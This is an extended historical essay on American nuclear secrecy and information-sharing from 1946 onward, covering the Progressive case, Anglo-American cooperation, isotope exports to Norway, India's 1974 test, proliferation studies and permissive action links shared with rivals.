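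By 1953 companies that wanted to build power reactors were pressing for access, and President Eisenhower wanted to offer peaceful nuclear technology to other countries. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged but let officials release data that could be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security", so they could accept a small risk in return for a benefit. Congress also told the Commission to review its secrets continuously, and added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for spreading information.

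In 1946 Congress assumed that helping a country build reactors would help it build weapons. By 1954 it was willing to help other countries build reactors and rely on safeguards to prevent them from using that help for weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission released most information on civilian reactors within a few years, and by January 1960 nearly everything about isolating and handling plutonium was public. Both power companies and governments that wanted a bomb could use that knowledge.

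Officials could not undo these releases, because the government read the 1954 Act as barring data that had left the restricted category from returning to it. According to Quist, some of the information released between 1955 and 1978 helped other countries work towards nuclear weapons more than officials had expected. In 1981 Congress allowed the Energy Department to limit the circulation of some of this material again, but anyone who had already collected it still had it.

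### One result from discovery to release

Suppose that in spring 1947 a chemist at one of the Commission's laboratories measures how quickly a uranium alloy corrodes in hot water. The result is useful for designing reactors, whether they produce power or plutonium. It becomes Restricted Data when she writes it in her notebook, before anyone stamps the page. The table shows how the rules of the time applied to this hypothetical result at each step.

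| Date | What happens | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1947 | The chemist records the measurement | Colleagues with a clearance who need it for their work |
| Summer 1947 | Her director approves her paper, but the reviewers refuse to release it because the guide protects reactor materials | The same people |
| August 1948 | The Commission opens much of physical science, except work on fission, weapons or elements heavier than thorium, which include uranium | The same people |
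| July 1955 | Under a new guide, reviewers lower the paper from Secret to Confidential | Also engineers at companies with an access permit, after a simpler background check |
| December 1956 | Reviewers release it under a guide revised for civilian reactors | Everyone, including Soviet engineers |

From 1948, her director could have released the paper himself if she had tested a steel with no connection to a reactor, because that work belonged to an unclassified field of research. In 1949 more than half of the technical papers published from the Commission's laboratories were released this way. How her actual result was treated depended on the word "uranium" in its title, even though a corrosion measurement might help a reactor designer no more than a good paper on steel would.

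An engineer working in his own garage could legally make the measurement under the born-secret reading, but the result would be Restricted Data and he would have no clearance. Quist points out that the engineer might not be allowed to possess his own result.

The rules delayed this paper's publication by nine and a half years. They delayed a Soviet designer by less, and perhaps not at all, because a competent laboratory with some uranium could repeat the experiment in a few months.

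### Klaus Fuchs at the declassification conference

Britain and Canada shared many of the wartime secrets with the United States, so the three governments needed to agree on what to release. Their officials held their first joint meeting in November 1947. The British delegation included Klaus Fuchs, who was later convicted of passing secrets to the Soviet Union. As a result of the meeting, the Commission revised its guide in March 1948.

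After Fuchs was arrested in February 1950, the Commission said he had attended a 1947 conference that advised on what to declassify, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. According to an FBI summary of his case, the British scientific office in Washington asked for his clearance on 22 October, Commission general manager Carroll Wilson granted it on 7 November, and Fuchs landed in New York four days later.

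The FBI had no record of a request to check him. In 1950 Wilson explained that the Commission accepted British and Canadian clearances of their own staff, just as those countries accepted American ones. This seemed reasonable for a scientist who had already worked at Los Alamos, but the Army had also accepted a British clearance for his work there without checking him itself.

The conference probably gave Fuchs few new technical facts, but he could have learned from it which facts the three governments thought most worth hiding. Tolman's committee had not wanted to give even its own reviewers that kind of overview.

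Fuchs's spying also made the reviewers' estimates unreliable. They had to guess how much a release would help the Soviet Union, and releasing what Fuchs had already handed over would often have given it almost no help. Keeping those facts secret still slowed American researchers. It may have delayed countries without spies at Los Alamos, but the Commission's test was about potential enemies, which in 1947 mainly meant the Soviet Union. To prosecute Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for espionage in 1951, the government itself had to declassify some Restricted Data.

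### What secrecy cost and what it bought

Most of the evidence on the harms of secrecy is testimony from people who worked under the rules. Leo Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that the rule against sharing information between groups had stopped American scientists from realising, in autumn 1940, that they could make enough uranium-235 for bombs. British scientists, who could talk to each other more freely, worked it out and told the Americans in mid-1941. Szilard thought that without this delay the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe in 1944. His example doesn't establish that, because the project still had to build its enormous plants, but it is plausible that the rule delayed the start by some months.

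The Navy had been developing thermal diffusion, an enrichment method, since before 1942, but the Manhattan Project did not take it up until 1944. According to Szilard, at least two scientists broke the rules to get word of it to Oppenheimer, whose colleagues then formally asked for information they already had. An Army representative told senators that the resulting plant shortened the war by a week.

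*Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* lists other harms from the following decades. Scientists repeated each other's work because they could not read about it. Few people could review a secret report, and sometimes none of them was an expert, so more errors survived. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission said it had trouble filling posts because scientists did not want to give up publishing, and a 1970 Defense Department report described a similar problem at secret laboratories. The 1970 report also said that the 1946 decision to publish wartime work on microwave electronics and computers had significantly increased the American lead in both.

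None of this evidence measures how much faster the same research would have gone without secrecy. Microwave electronics and computers may have advanced quickly for other reasons, such as strong demand from companies. The Commission's recruitment problem is better evidence because officials reported it against their own interest.

Officials also used secrecy for purposes that had nothing to do with the bomb. In 1947 and 1948 the Commission's managers told its classification staff not to release documents on wartime radiation experiments on people, citing public relations and possible lawsuits among their reasons. Quist calls this apparently improper. Outsiders could not easily have challenged it, because they would first have had to know that the documents existed.

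Whether secrecy gained time depended on the kind of information. If Germany had hidden the discovery of fission in December 1938, laboratories elsewhere would probably have found it within months, since groups in Paris and Berkeley were already close. Groups in six countries began studying the possible uses of uranium between spring 1939 and the end of 1940. Hiding a basic discovery from countries with good physicists therefore gained little time, though in wartime even a few months could matter.

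The wartime project also succeeded under strict secrecy, so the drawbacks of secrecy were clearly bearable. Because the project employed most of the world's leading experts, many of the people who could have corrected an error or suggested a better method were already inside it. Secrecy does more harm when those people are outside, as they increasingly were after the scientists returned to their universities.

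The physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner made a different case for caution after a 1955 conference in Geneva, where American and Soviet scientists exchanged information on peaceful uses of atomic energy. They warned that the United States would struggle to stay ahead if the other side learned everything the Americans knew and the Americans learned nothing in return. In the formula above, a rival that reads without publishing gains as much from openness as any other reader but does not speed up the publishing country's work.

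The 1946 Act probably did little to delay the first Soviet bomb, because the Commission did not take over until January 1947, when the Soviet project already had most of what it would get from American sources. The Act more plausibly caused delay by protecting the production methods that the government never released, which Groves had always thought would be the hardest part for an outsider to rediscover. In 1972 the Commission still classified uranium isotope separation, weapons and naval reactors, long after it had opened most of its other programmes.

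### United States v. The Progressive

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine based in Wisconsin, refused to comply with the government. It planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by the journalist Howard Morland, titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". MTSU's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, an entry in a university encyclopedia of the First Amendment, reports that Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources. The government answered that the article still contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help others build a hydrogen bomb.

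If the born-secret reading is right, Morland's answer was no defence, because the definition covers "all data" wherever a writer found it. The government also argued that public information can become secret when someone combines it, if the result threatens immediate and irreparable harm. Groves's rules for the Smyth Report did not account for this danger. A librarian could have handed over every one of Morland's sources without doing anything wrong, but a reader could not have learned from any single source which facts belonged together.

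The case went to Robert Warren, a federal judge, who heard both sides before issuing a temporary restraining order on 9 March and scheduling a fuller hearing for the following week (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). American courts very rarely stop a publication in advance, and Warren believed that none had done so in quite this way. He wrote that ruling wrongly against the magazine would seriously infringe its First Amendment rights. But *U.S. v. The Progressive* quotes him as saying that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", in which case the right to publish would not matter.

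Late in March Warren issued a preliminary injunction that prohibited the magazine from publishing anything in the article that the Secretary of Energy had designated as Restricted Data. He found that the government had met the requirements of the Act. He found that it had also met a stricter test, used by two Supreme Court justices in the Pentagon Papers case in 1971, which required grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. He did not think that removing the technical parts would hinder the magazine's aim of informing public debate.

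Warren gave more weight to how bad each possible mistake would be than to how likely it was. Annihilation outweighs almost anything if its probability is ignored. To estimate that probability, he would have had to ask which governments lacked the information and could have used it. A country without fissile material could not have used the article for years, and the Soviet Union had been testing hydrogen bombs for more than two decades by 1979.

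The magazine appealed, but before a higher court ruled, someone else published essentially the same information. The government dropped its lawsuit because an injunction against one magazine could no longer keep the information secret. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dismissed the appeal on 1 October. It never decided whether Congress had meant to make a private person's work secret from the moment it was created, or whether the Constitution would have allowed it. Warren's injunction was a preliminary order, meant to last only until a full trial, which never took place.

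The court orders delayed the article by less than seven months. By going to court, the government also showed readers that Morland had found something real, which he could not have proved himself. Without the case, a foreign weapons designer who read the article in a small political magazine would have had much less reason to believe it.

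## Britain, Norway and India as recipients of American nuclear information

Most of the governments that asked the United States for atomic information after the Second World War were friendly. American officials had to judge what these governments might build with it and whether they could keep it secret from the Soviet Union. Britain wanted a bomb, Norway wanted a tiny amount of radioactive iron for a steel laboratory, and India wanted a nuclear industry.

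### Britain loses its partner

British physicists were ahead of the Americans in 1941. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Roosevelt offered the British a joint project that year, but they showed no enthusiasm for it. A year later Britain could not spare the steel or skilled men for even a pilot enrichment plant, and the Americans had become reluctant to let British scientists into their project. Churchill and Roosevelt agreed on terms for cooperation in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Scientists working on the same part of the project could exchange everything, but exchanges on the design and running of large plants needed case-by-case approval. Neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent.

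At Hyde Park in September 1944, in the same paper that rejected Bohr's proposal, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the defeat of Japan. Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about this promise.

Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King signed a vaguely worded agreement in November 1945 that called for "full and effective cooperation". Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes the quarrel that followed. Attlee thought the phrase covered the help Britain needed to build plutonium reactors, since it had given up such work at home during the war for the joint project. Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. American officials also disliked putting a plutonium plant in a country so exposed to attack.

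The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 then barred the exchange. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did not learn about the wartime agreements until May 1947. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes two leading Republican senators, Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg, as outraged that Britain had a veto over the American bomb. Another senator was astonished to hear that the British knew how to make an atomic bomb.

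By then a small group of British ministers had secretly decided to build their own bomb. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, told them that Britain could not accept an American monopoly, and that "we've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it". The cut-off strengthened his case but was only part of the reason, because British officials had already begun planning for plutonium production in September 1945.

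### Uranium in exchange for information

The United States reopened the question of sharing information with Britain because it was short of uranium ore. The two countries had split new uranium equally since July 1946. Britain was stockpiling ore it could not yet use, while American plants faced running at a fraction of their capacity without it. Vandenberg wanted to make economic aid to Britain conditional on the ore. The State Department refused to link aid to ore, and the Americans offered information instead.

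The Commission's lawyers based their legal case for this on the Act's phrase "the common defense and security". They argued that the law allowed an exchange with Britain if it made the United States safer. But the military had to confirm that it did.

The three governments adopted the arrangement on 7 January 1948. The United States got all the uranium mined in the Belgian Congo for two years, with a claim on British stocks if that was not enough, and Britain gave up its veto. In return, the Americans would exchange information in nine areas, which did not include weapons but did include health and safety, extraction chemistry, the properties of reactor materials and the design of natural-uranium power reactors. The American official who suggested calling the arrangement a *modus vivendi* knew that diplomats mostly used the term for adversaries who had to get along, and he privately thought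 it accurate.

Britain kept its side of the agreement, but the American information came slowly. In spring 1948 three American reactor specialists visited Harwell, the main British atomic laboratory, and realised that the planned British reactors were meant more for producing plutonium than electricity. The British embassy had already told the State Department about the weapons programme in March, so this should not have been a surprise. The visitors also rated their hosts' abilities highly, which alarmed Lewis Strauss.

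Strauss, one of the five Atomic Energy Commissioners, divided the knowledge needed for a bomb into nuclear principles, production technology and weapon design. He thought the Smyth Report had given away most of the principles, and that an exchange on reactor materials would give away production technology. He told the Secretary of Defense that he did not object to Britain having atomic bombs but opposed its making them, because information might leak from Britain or an invader might capture the plants. His colleagues answered that the British already knew enough to build a bomb alone, and in July approved the exchange over his dissent.

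The programme then nearly ended after Cyril Smith, a metallurgist who had helped to prepare plutonium for the wartime bombs, offered to visit Harwell during a family holiday in England. The Commission's research director authorised him by letter to discuss the "basic metallurgy of plutonium". This could pass as reactor science because plutonium was also a promising reactor fuel, but bomb-makers need the same knowledge. Strauss saw the letter on 12 August and telephoned Hickenlooper. The acting chairman sent repeated cables to Smith, who was touring Scotland and the Lake District and had not yet been to Harwell.

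Smith had disclosed nothing, but Hickenlooper and Vandenberg still concluded that the Commission could not control the exchange, and the exchange shrank further. Their suspicion had some basis, because the officials had sorted information by subject, and a subject such as plutonium metallurgy applies to both reactors and bombs.

### Fuchs and the partnership that never started

In January 1949 Oppenheimer hosted a group of American officials and scientists at Princeton to work out a better policy on sharing nuclear information. They judged that American help would speed up the British bomb but would not affect the timing of the Soviet one. They favoured a full exchange, including information on weapons, if the United States, Britain and Canada placed their plants where an enemy was least likely to reach them, which in practice meant North America.

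By the end of the year the British had accepted most of this. They offered to limit themselves to two production reactors and a small enrichment plant, and to send their weapons scientists into a joint programme. They would trade plutonium for finished bombs, keep a limited number of those at home and store the rest in Canada. They reserved the right to keep developing their own weapons where this did not interfere. In January 1950 two State Department officials thought most of the remaining differences were negotiable, although the Commissioners were less enthusiastic. The officials also wrote that "information is valuable only if the recipient is in a position to use it", whereas the existing exchange offered Britain information on industrial uses while asking it not to build the plants it needed to apply that information.

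On 2 February Strauss told his fellow Commissioners that Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying. The talks stopped. Hewlett and Duncan think the news ended hopes for an integrated programme, but that Congress might well have blocked one anyway.

Sources disagree about what the confession did to the small exchange that already existed. Brown writes that it ended the *modus vivendi*. *What's the Context?* (2020), by the British Foreign Office's historians, says that the governments suspended their talks but that the fundamentals of atomic cooperation did not change. Arneson's memorandum, apparently written for the Bermuda conference of 1953, supports the milder account. It describes the *modus vivendi* as still in force and the exchange in the nine areas as continuing, though more restricted than Britain wanted.

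In September 1948 an American defence official told the head of the British scientific mission that some people feared information given to Britain would reach Moscow. The British scientist rejected this and pointed out that Britain had more than once invited the Americans to review its precautions, and that they had not yet accepted. The fear was better founded than either man knew, because Fuchs, who was then at Harwell, was a Soviet agent. So was Donald Maclean, the diplomat who had brought the news of the British bomb and had served on the group that drafted the principles of the 1948 agreement. Maclean defected in 1951.

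The 1946 cut-off came too late to protect what Fuchs had learned at Los Alamos, where American citizens were also spying, but it kept later American weapons work away from Harwell while he was there. With a full exchange from 1946, he would probably have seen much of that work. This is the best argument for the cut-off, though hardly anyone who voted for it could have made it at the time.

### What the cut-off delayed and what it cost

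Britain tested a plutonium bomb in October 1952, five years and nine months after the ministers' decision. We can only guess how much sooner it would have done so with American help. British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, but Groves had largely excluded them from plutonium production, so they needed more help with production than with design. They had to develop their own type of reactor. When American officials visited in November 1949, two production reactors and their chemical plants were well advanced but not finished.

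Britain was probably waiting for plutonium, in which case most of any time saved on the reactors would have brought the test forward. Drawings of the American reactors at Hanford and a few engineers who had run them might have saved a year, perhaps two. A much larger saving is hard to believe, because the whole project took less than six years in a poor country with other things to pay for. The 1949 deal might have given Britain bombs even sooner, because the Americans would have supplied them ready-made.

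The United States did not prevent a British bomb, and Britain built the large atomic plants that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep out of the British Isles. In 1949 Britain was ready to limit its plants in exchange for information and weapons, but once the talks failed it had no reason to do so. Meanwhile, Britain used scarce money and people to solve problems that the Americans had already solved.

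Sir Leonard Owen, an engineer in the British programme, called the 1946 Act probably one of the best things that had happened, because "it made us work and think for ourselves", according to the UK Defence Journal. Owen was praising his own side's achievement, but a country that has to solve a problem alone gains know-how that it would not get from another country's drawings, and it is then harder to influence by threatening to withhold them.

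Britain and the United States did not restore their nuclear cooperation until 1958. Churchill returned to office in 1951 expecting to shame Washington into sharing, but achieved nothing tangible. His government decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb. Relations then collapsed over the Suez crisis of 1956. The Americans changed their minds mainly because the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. Harold Macmillan, the new prime minister, wrote to President Eisenhower, "What are we going to do about these Russians?", and soon went to Washington to agree on a fresh start. Congress amended the law in the summer of 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which restored exchanges on nuclear weapons.

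The amended law allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own. Britain qualified because it had tested a hydrogen bomb by then. The condition reduced the risk, because the designs would mostly give such an ally a better or cheaper bomb and would do little to help it get one sooner. But every other ally could also see that it would have to build a bomb first to get American help.

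### One millicurie of iron for Norway

The same Commissioners had meanwhile fought over a much smaller matter, whether to sell radioisotopes abroad. Radioisotopes are unstable forms of an element, and scientists can use their radiation to follow them through a body, a plant or a piece of metal. Before the war, American physicists had made tiny amounts in cyclotrons and sent some to colleagues in Europe. The government's reactor at Oak Ridge could make far more, but from 1946 foreigners could not buy any. By mid-1947 Oak Ridge had 96 unfilled foreign requests, 73 of them for medical research and treatment, according to *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953* (Creager, 2009).

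The Commissioners agreed that none of the isotopes proposed for export could directly help anyone make a bomb. But they thought that experience with isotopes would help foreign scientists develop atomic energy, and might help with radiological weapons. The expected benefits of exporting were goodwill in Europe, published results from foreign users, and easier negotiations over uranium. One staff memorandum added that the list of applicants would be useful to intelligence, because a well-known physicist who never applied might be doing more dangerous work. Flerov had similarly inferred secret work from the absence of fission papers in American journals.

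On 19 August 1947 the Commission voted four to one to allow isotope exports. Strauss dissented. He had argued that if the Commission would not ship isotopes to Russia, it should not ship them anywhere, because it could not control where they ended up.

The majority required foreign laboratories to use the isotopes for the stated purpose, report their results and admit qualified visitors of any nationality. Creager points out that this meant accepting American intelligence-gathering. By the end of 1948 the Commission had sent 356 shipments abroad, about nine in ten of them for medicine or physiology.

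Strauss asked for a monthly record of every shipment and went through it himself. In spring 1949 he found a shipment of one millicurie of iron-59, sent on 28 April to the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment for a study of how iron moves through steel at high temperatures. Hickenlooper was then accusing David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, of "incredible mismanagement". He raised the shipment at public hearings in June, along with others to Finland and France. The French recipient was the laboratory of Joliot-Curie, who had refused Szilard's pact in 1939 and was now an outspoken communist.

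| Recipient | What the critics said about its use | What they said about the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian defence laboratory | The steel research might help to build jet engines | It did military work, though Norway had just joined NATO |
| Finnish laboratories | Some of the work was in the physical sciences, not medicine | Finland had signed a pact with the Soviet Union in 1948 |
| The Joliot-Curie laboratory in France | The results might not serve humanitarian ends | Its head was a communist |

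The critics' main complaint against Norway, an American ally, was about how useful the isotopes were, while their main complaint against Finland and France was about who else might get them. Strauss combined the two when he told the hearings that the real issue was the "indiscriminate dissemination of knowledge on atomic energy". He was treating a shipment of iron as if it were a set of technical plans. A shipment could speed up the Soviet bomb only if Soviet scientists got the isotope and learned something from it that they could not easily find out for themselves. The reliability of the Norwegians therefore hardly mattered if the isotope was no use to the Soviets.

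In his testimony on 13 June, Oppenheimer addressed only the isotopes' usefulness. He said they were no more use in developing atomic weapons than a shovel. He also said he knew of no way in which Russia could use American isotopes to strengthen its war machine, according to the press caption in Getty Images' *J.Robert Oppenheimer Testifying*. His claims went a little further than the Commission's discussion in 1947, which had allowed for some indirect help, but they were close to the truth. Iron-59 loses half its radioactivity in about six weeks, so nobody could store it for long. The Soviet Union had also been running reactors since December 1946 and could make such isotopes itself, although the senators did not know that. Even if every shipment had gone to Moscow, the Soviet Union would have gained almost no time.

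The 1946 Act banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy, which it defined as all energy released by nuclear changes. Hickenlooper also argued at the hearings that an isotope was itself atomic energy, because matter is equivalent to energy. Oppenheimer replied that by this definition coal, oil and people were atomic energy too. A majority of the Joint Committee sided with the Commission that October, according to AIP's *Radioactive Isotopes* in *Physics Today*. In 1951 the Commission raised the number of isotopes for export from 26 to 99 and allowed industrial uses.

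The restrictions mostly damaged American influence. Britain and Canada had started selling isotopes with fewer conditions, and within a year of Britain's first exports, Harwell was shipping more abroad than Oak Ridge. So a laboratory that the Americans refused could usually buy from another supplier, which told Washington nothing about the laboratory's work.

Strauss was still pursuing the matter nearly five years later. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Sixteen*, he wrote to the physicist Isidor Rabi that he had evidence that one of the Norwegian recipients was a communist. Even if this was true, it did not change what anyone could do with a millicurie of iron.

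### Atoms for Peace and the Indian test

In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers should help other countries use atomic energy peacefully. The programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, offered far more than isotopes. The 1954 Act let the Commission make cooperation agreements with other governments. At the Geneva conference of August 1955, scientists from the nuclear powers presented papers on reactors and on the chemical processing of used fuel. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic programme, presided over the conference.

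India made thorough use of the new openness. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, and the United States sold India the heavy water to run it. The reactor, CIRUS, started up in 1960. It used natural uranium and produced plutonium well suited to bombs. India had promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors checked, because the agreements predated the international inspection system. In 1964 Indian engineers finished a plant at Trombay, near Bombay, to extract the plutonium. They used a process that the Americans had made public, and an American engineering firm helped with the plans. American laboratories also trained more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers between 1955 and 1974, who gained know-how they could not get from the Geneva papers.

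On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that contained plutonium from CIRUS. The Indian government said the explosion was peaceful and so did not break its promise. Canada, which had warned in 1971 that it would not accept this interpretation, ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The main nuclear exporting countries then began to coordinate their controls in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

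The suppliers had worried too little about what India itself might do. Strauss had asked whether Norway would pass on what it received, but asking the same about India would not have revealed the problem, because the information and equipment stayed in India.

Without the reactor, the heavy water and the training, India's engineers would surely have needed several more years to produce plutonium. But India had a plant that could separate plutonium about ten years before its test, and for most of that decade the test date depended on politics and design work, neither of which was moving fast. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, which strengthened the case of Indians who wanted one. Bhabha, the most powerful of them, died in 1966, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi did not approve preparations for a test until 1972. By the reasoning used earlier for the Soviet bomb, saving years on plutonium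 does not bring a test forward if something else is delaying it.

That may understate the suppliers' responsibility. Leaders are more likely to consider a bomb when their own scientists can tell them that they already have the plutonium, and Bhabha said in 1964 that India could build one in eighteen months. If the help made the decision easier, it had an effect that a construction timetable does not show.

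### Statistical studies of nuclear assistance

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested this idea across many countries in "Spreading Temptation", published in *International Security* in 2009. He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Using regressions on yearly data for each country, he tested whether countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire a weapon, controlling for factors such as industrial capacity and military rivalry. They were, and the association was stronger for countries that were often in military disputes. Fuhrmann's explanation, which fits India well, is that civilian help gives a country trained people and equipment, so a bomb looks cheaper and more feasible when a threat appears later.

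In "Importing the Bomb", published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* the same year, Matthew Kroenig argued that the kind of help matters. He looked only at what he called sensitive assistance, meaning help with designing a bomb, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help in building plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. States that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig reasoned that they could skip design stages, learn from people with experience and spend less.

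Both results should be interpreted in light of how rarely countries seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Well over a hundred countries have signed civilian agreements, and only a small fraction ever started a weapons programme. Suppose that a country has a 1 in 500 chance of starting one in a given year, and that civilian help triples it (both figures are invented). Over twenty years, its chance rises from about 4 per cent to about 11 per cent. The increase is serious, but the country will still most likely never try. Kroenig's finding rests on even fewer events, because fewer than ten states acquired nuclear weapons in the second half of the century. Much of the pattern comes from China, Israel and Pakistan, which had Soviet, French and Chinese help respectively, so the estimate could change a lot if historians reclassified one of them.

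Critics of Fuhrmann, Kroenig among them, replied in *International Security* in 2010. Cause and effect may be reversed, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civilian agreements first. Fuhrmann tried to allow for this statistically, but no regression can fully correct for intentions that governments hid. Scholars also disagree about which states had weapons programmes and when they began, as Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan warned in 2009. India, for example, can be counted as a nuclear-armed state from 1974, when it tested a nuclear device, or from the late 1980s, when it had weapons it could use.

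Later work has tended to support the narrower claim. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) found that countries were more likely to pursue weapons if they received technical help with the nuclear fuel cycle from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nicholas Miller (2017), in "Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation", found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argued that a power programme makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Miller's finding does not strictly contradict Fuhrmann's, because signing agreements is different from running power stations, but it suggests that help with reactors alone adds less risk than help with making fissile material.

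None of these studies isolates the effect of written information. Agreements usually came with training, equipment or fuel, so the regressions cannot show whether Indian engineers learned more from the papers from Geneva or from the months they spent in American laboratories.

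## Sharing nuclear safety technology with rival states

American officials worried about what Britain, Norway or India might do with nuclear information, but in the 1960s they also began to worry about what could happen if the Soviet Union lacked the information needed to build permissive action links. A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code held by a higher authority, so a thief or mutinous officer who had the weapon could not use it. An unauthorised Soviet launch could kill as many Americans as a deliberate one, so the United States would be safer if Soviet weapons had such locks too.

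### American locks and a hint to Moscow

The Americans first had to secure their own weapons. In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, sometimes with a single American sentry to stop the pilot from taking off. After reading their report, President Kennedy halted the dispersal of weapons to NATO allies, and engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory began a crash programme to develop locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness. Officials changed the locks' name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action links, hoping it would sound less restrictive to the military.

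On 6 June 1962, Kennedy issued *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which committed the government to buying the devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those it had not yet sent. The order covered American forces as well as allied ones.

The Cuban missile crisis followed in October. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms-control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Later accounts treat the speech as a deliberate hint to the Soviet Union. McNaughton explained what the locks were for, but not how to build one, and presented them as a step a country could take for its own safety without waiting for a treaty. The law on Restricted Data would have made it difficult to tell the Soviets much more, but they hardly needed more. Soviet engineers could design a lock themselves, and they could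 learn from the speech that another nuclear power had found locks practical and worth paying for. A public speech also spared both governments a negotiation, which either might have found embarrassing so soon after Cuba.

It is hard to tell whether the hint made any difference. Mark Kramer (1995), a historian who used East German, Czechoslovak, Polish and Hungarian archives, argues that the missile crisis influenced how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, arranged control of its nuclear weapons in the mid-1960s. Soviet leaders had just sent nuclear warheads to Cuba, thousands of miles away, and had good reason to think about who could fire them. They might have wanted locks by 1965 even if McNaughton had never spoken. In that case the speech would have led them to adopt locks only slightly sooner, though it also had little downside.

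### Ding's explanation

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why the United States has shared some nuclear safety and security technologies with rivals and withheld others. He thinks the danger of an accident in the other country only partly explains these decisions. According to Hatz's summary of the study, sharing a more complex technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

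Complex safety technology is harder to share because the recipient needs know-how as well as the basic idea. A speech is enough to convey the idea of a lock, but modern use controls depend much more closely on the weapon they protect. An engineer helping to install one has to ask how the weapon works, and the owner has to decide whether to answer. The helper also reveals something about its own weapons, because its advice is likely to be based on them. People who have worked together for years have a better idea of which questions are safe to ask and whether the other side is asking for the reason it gives.

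This fits the events of 1962 well. The United States and the Soviet Union had nearly gone to war two months before the speech, and their weapons scientists barely knew each other. The Americans could still pass on a simple idea.

In the 1990s, Russia needed money and equipment as well as ideas. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Congress authorised up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle its weapons. The United States supplied protective blankets and containers for moving warheads, and upgrades for the railway wagons that carried them. The two countries' weapons laboratories also worked together to protect fissile material from theft. They installed barriers and detectors and kept accurate inventories, often at sites that had relied on guards and the loyalty of their staff.

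In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and in February 1992 the directors of the main weapons laboratories exchanged visits. A December 1994 agreement let the two sides exchange unclassified information on the safety and security of warheads. Both governments still kept their warhead designs secret, and Russia kept the Americans out of some of its most sensitive plants. Most of the cooperation ended in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

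American laboratories also worked with China, but the United States did not provide permissive action links, which Chinese scientists reportedly asked about. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, took part in the laboratories' exchanges with both countries. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, power, safety and security that was "eager to learn". From the mid-1990s the two countries' laboratories worked together on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated the methods at a civilian institute near Beijing. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the laboratory programme ended.

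Later cooperation mostly dealt with civilian facilities and the danger of terrorism, where neither side had to discuss its warheads. The two governments agreed in 2011 to set up a nuclear security centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme with Chinese nuclear experts that ran from 2014 to 2020 and drew on long relationships between the two countries' scientists. Even this kind of contact has since shrunk. According to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has "derailed official engagement on nuclear security". NTI helped to hold unofficial talks at the centre in July 2026.

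| Recipient | What the United States shared | What it withheld | Contact between the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1962 | The purpose of the locks and the fact that it was using them | How they worked | Slight |
| Russia, 1990s | Equipment, training and methods for protecting warheads and fissile material | Warhead designs | Close, and growing since 1988 |
| China, 1990s | Methods for protecting and accounting for material | Permissive action links | A few years old, and broken off in 1999 |

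Ding's account explains the difference between the Soviet Union in 1962 and China in the 1990s better than hostility does, since the United States had much warmer relations with China. The comparison between Russia and China is less conclusive. Russia had tens of thousands of warheads, unpaid guards and a collapsing economy, while China had a few hundred warheads and a stable government. The United States had much more reason to help Russia, so it might have done more for Russia even if American scientists had known their Russian and Chinese counterparts equally well. Trust also comes partly from cooperation. The laboratories came to trust each other by working together, and their governments let them start because the danger seemed urgent.

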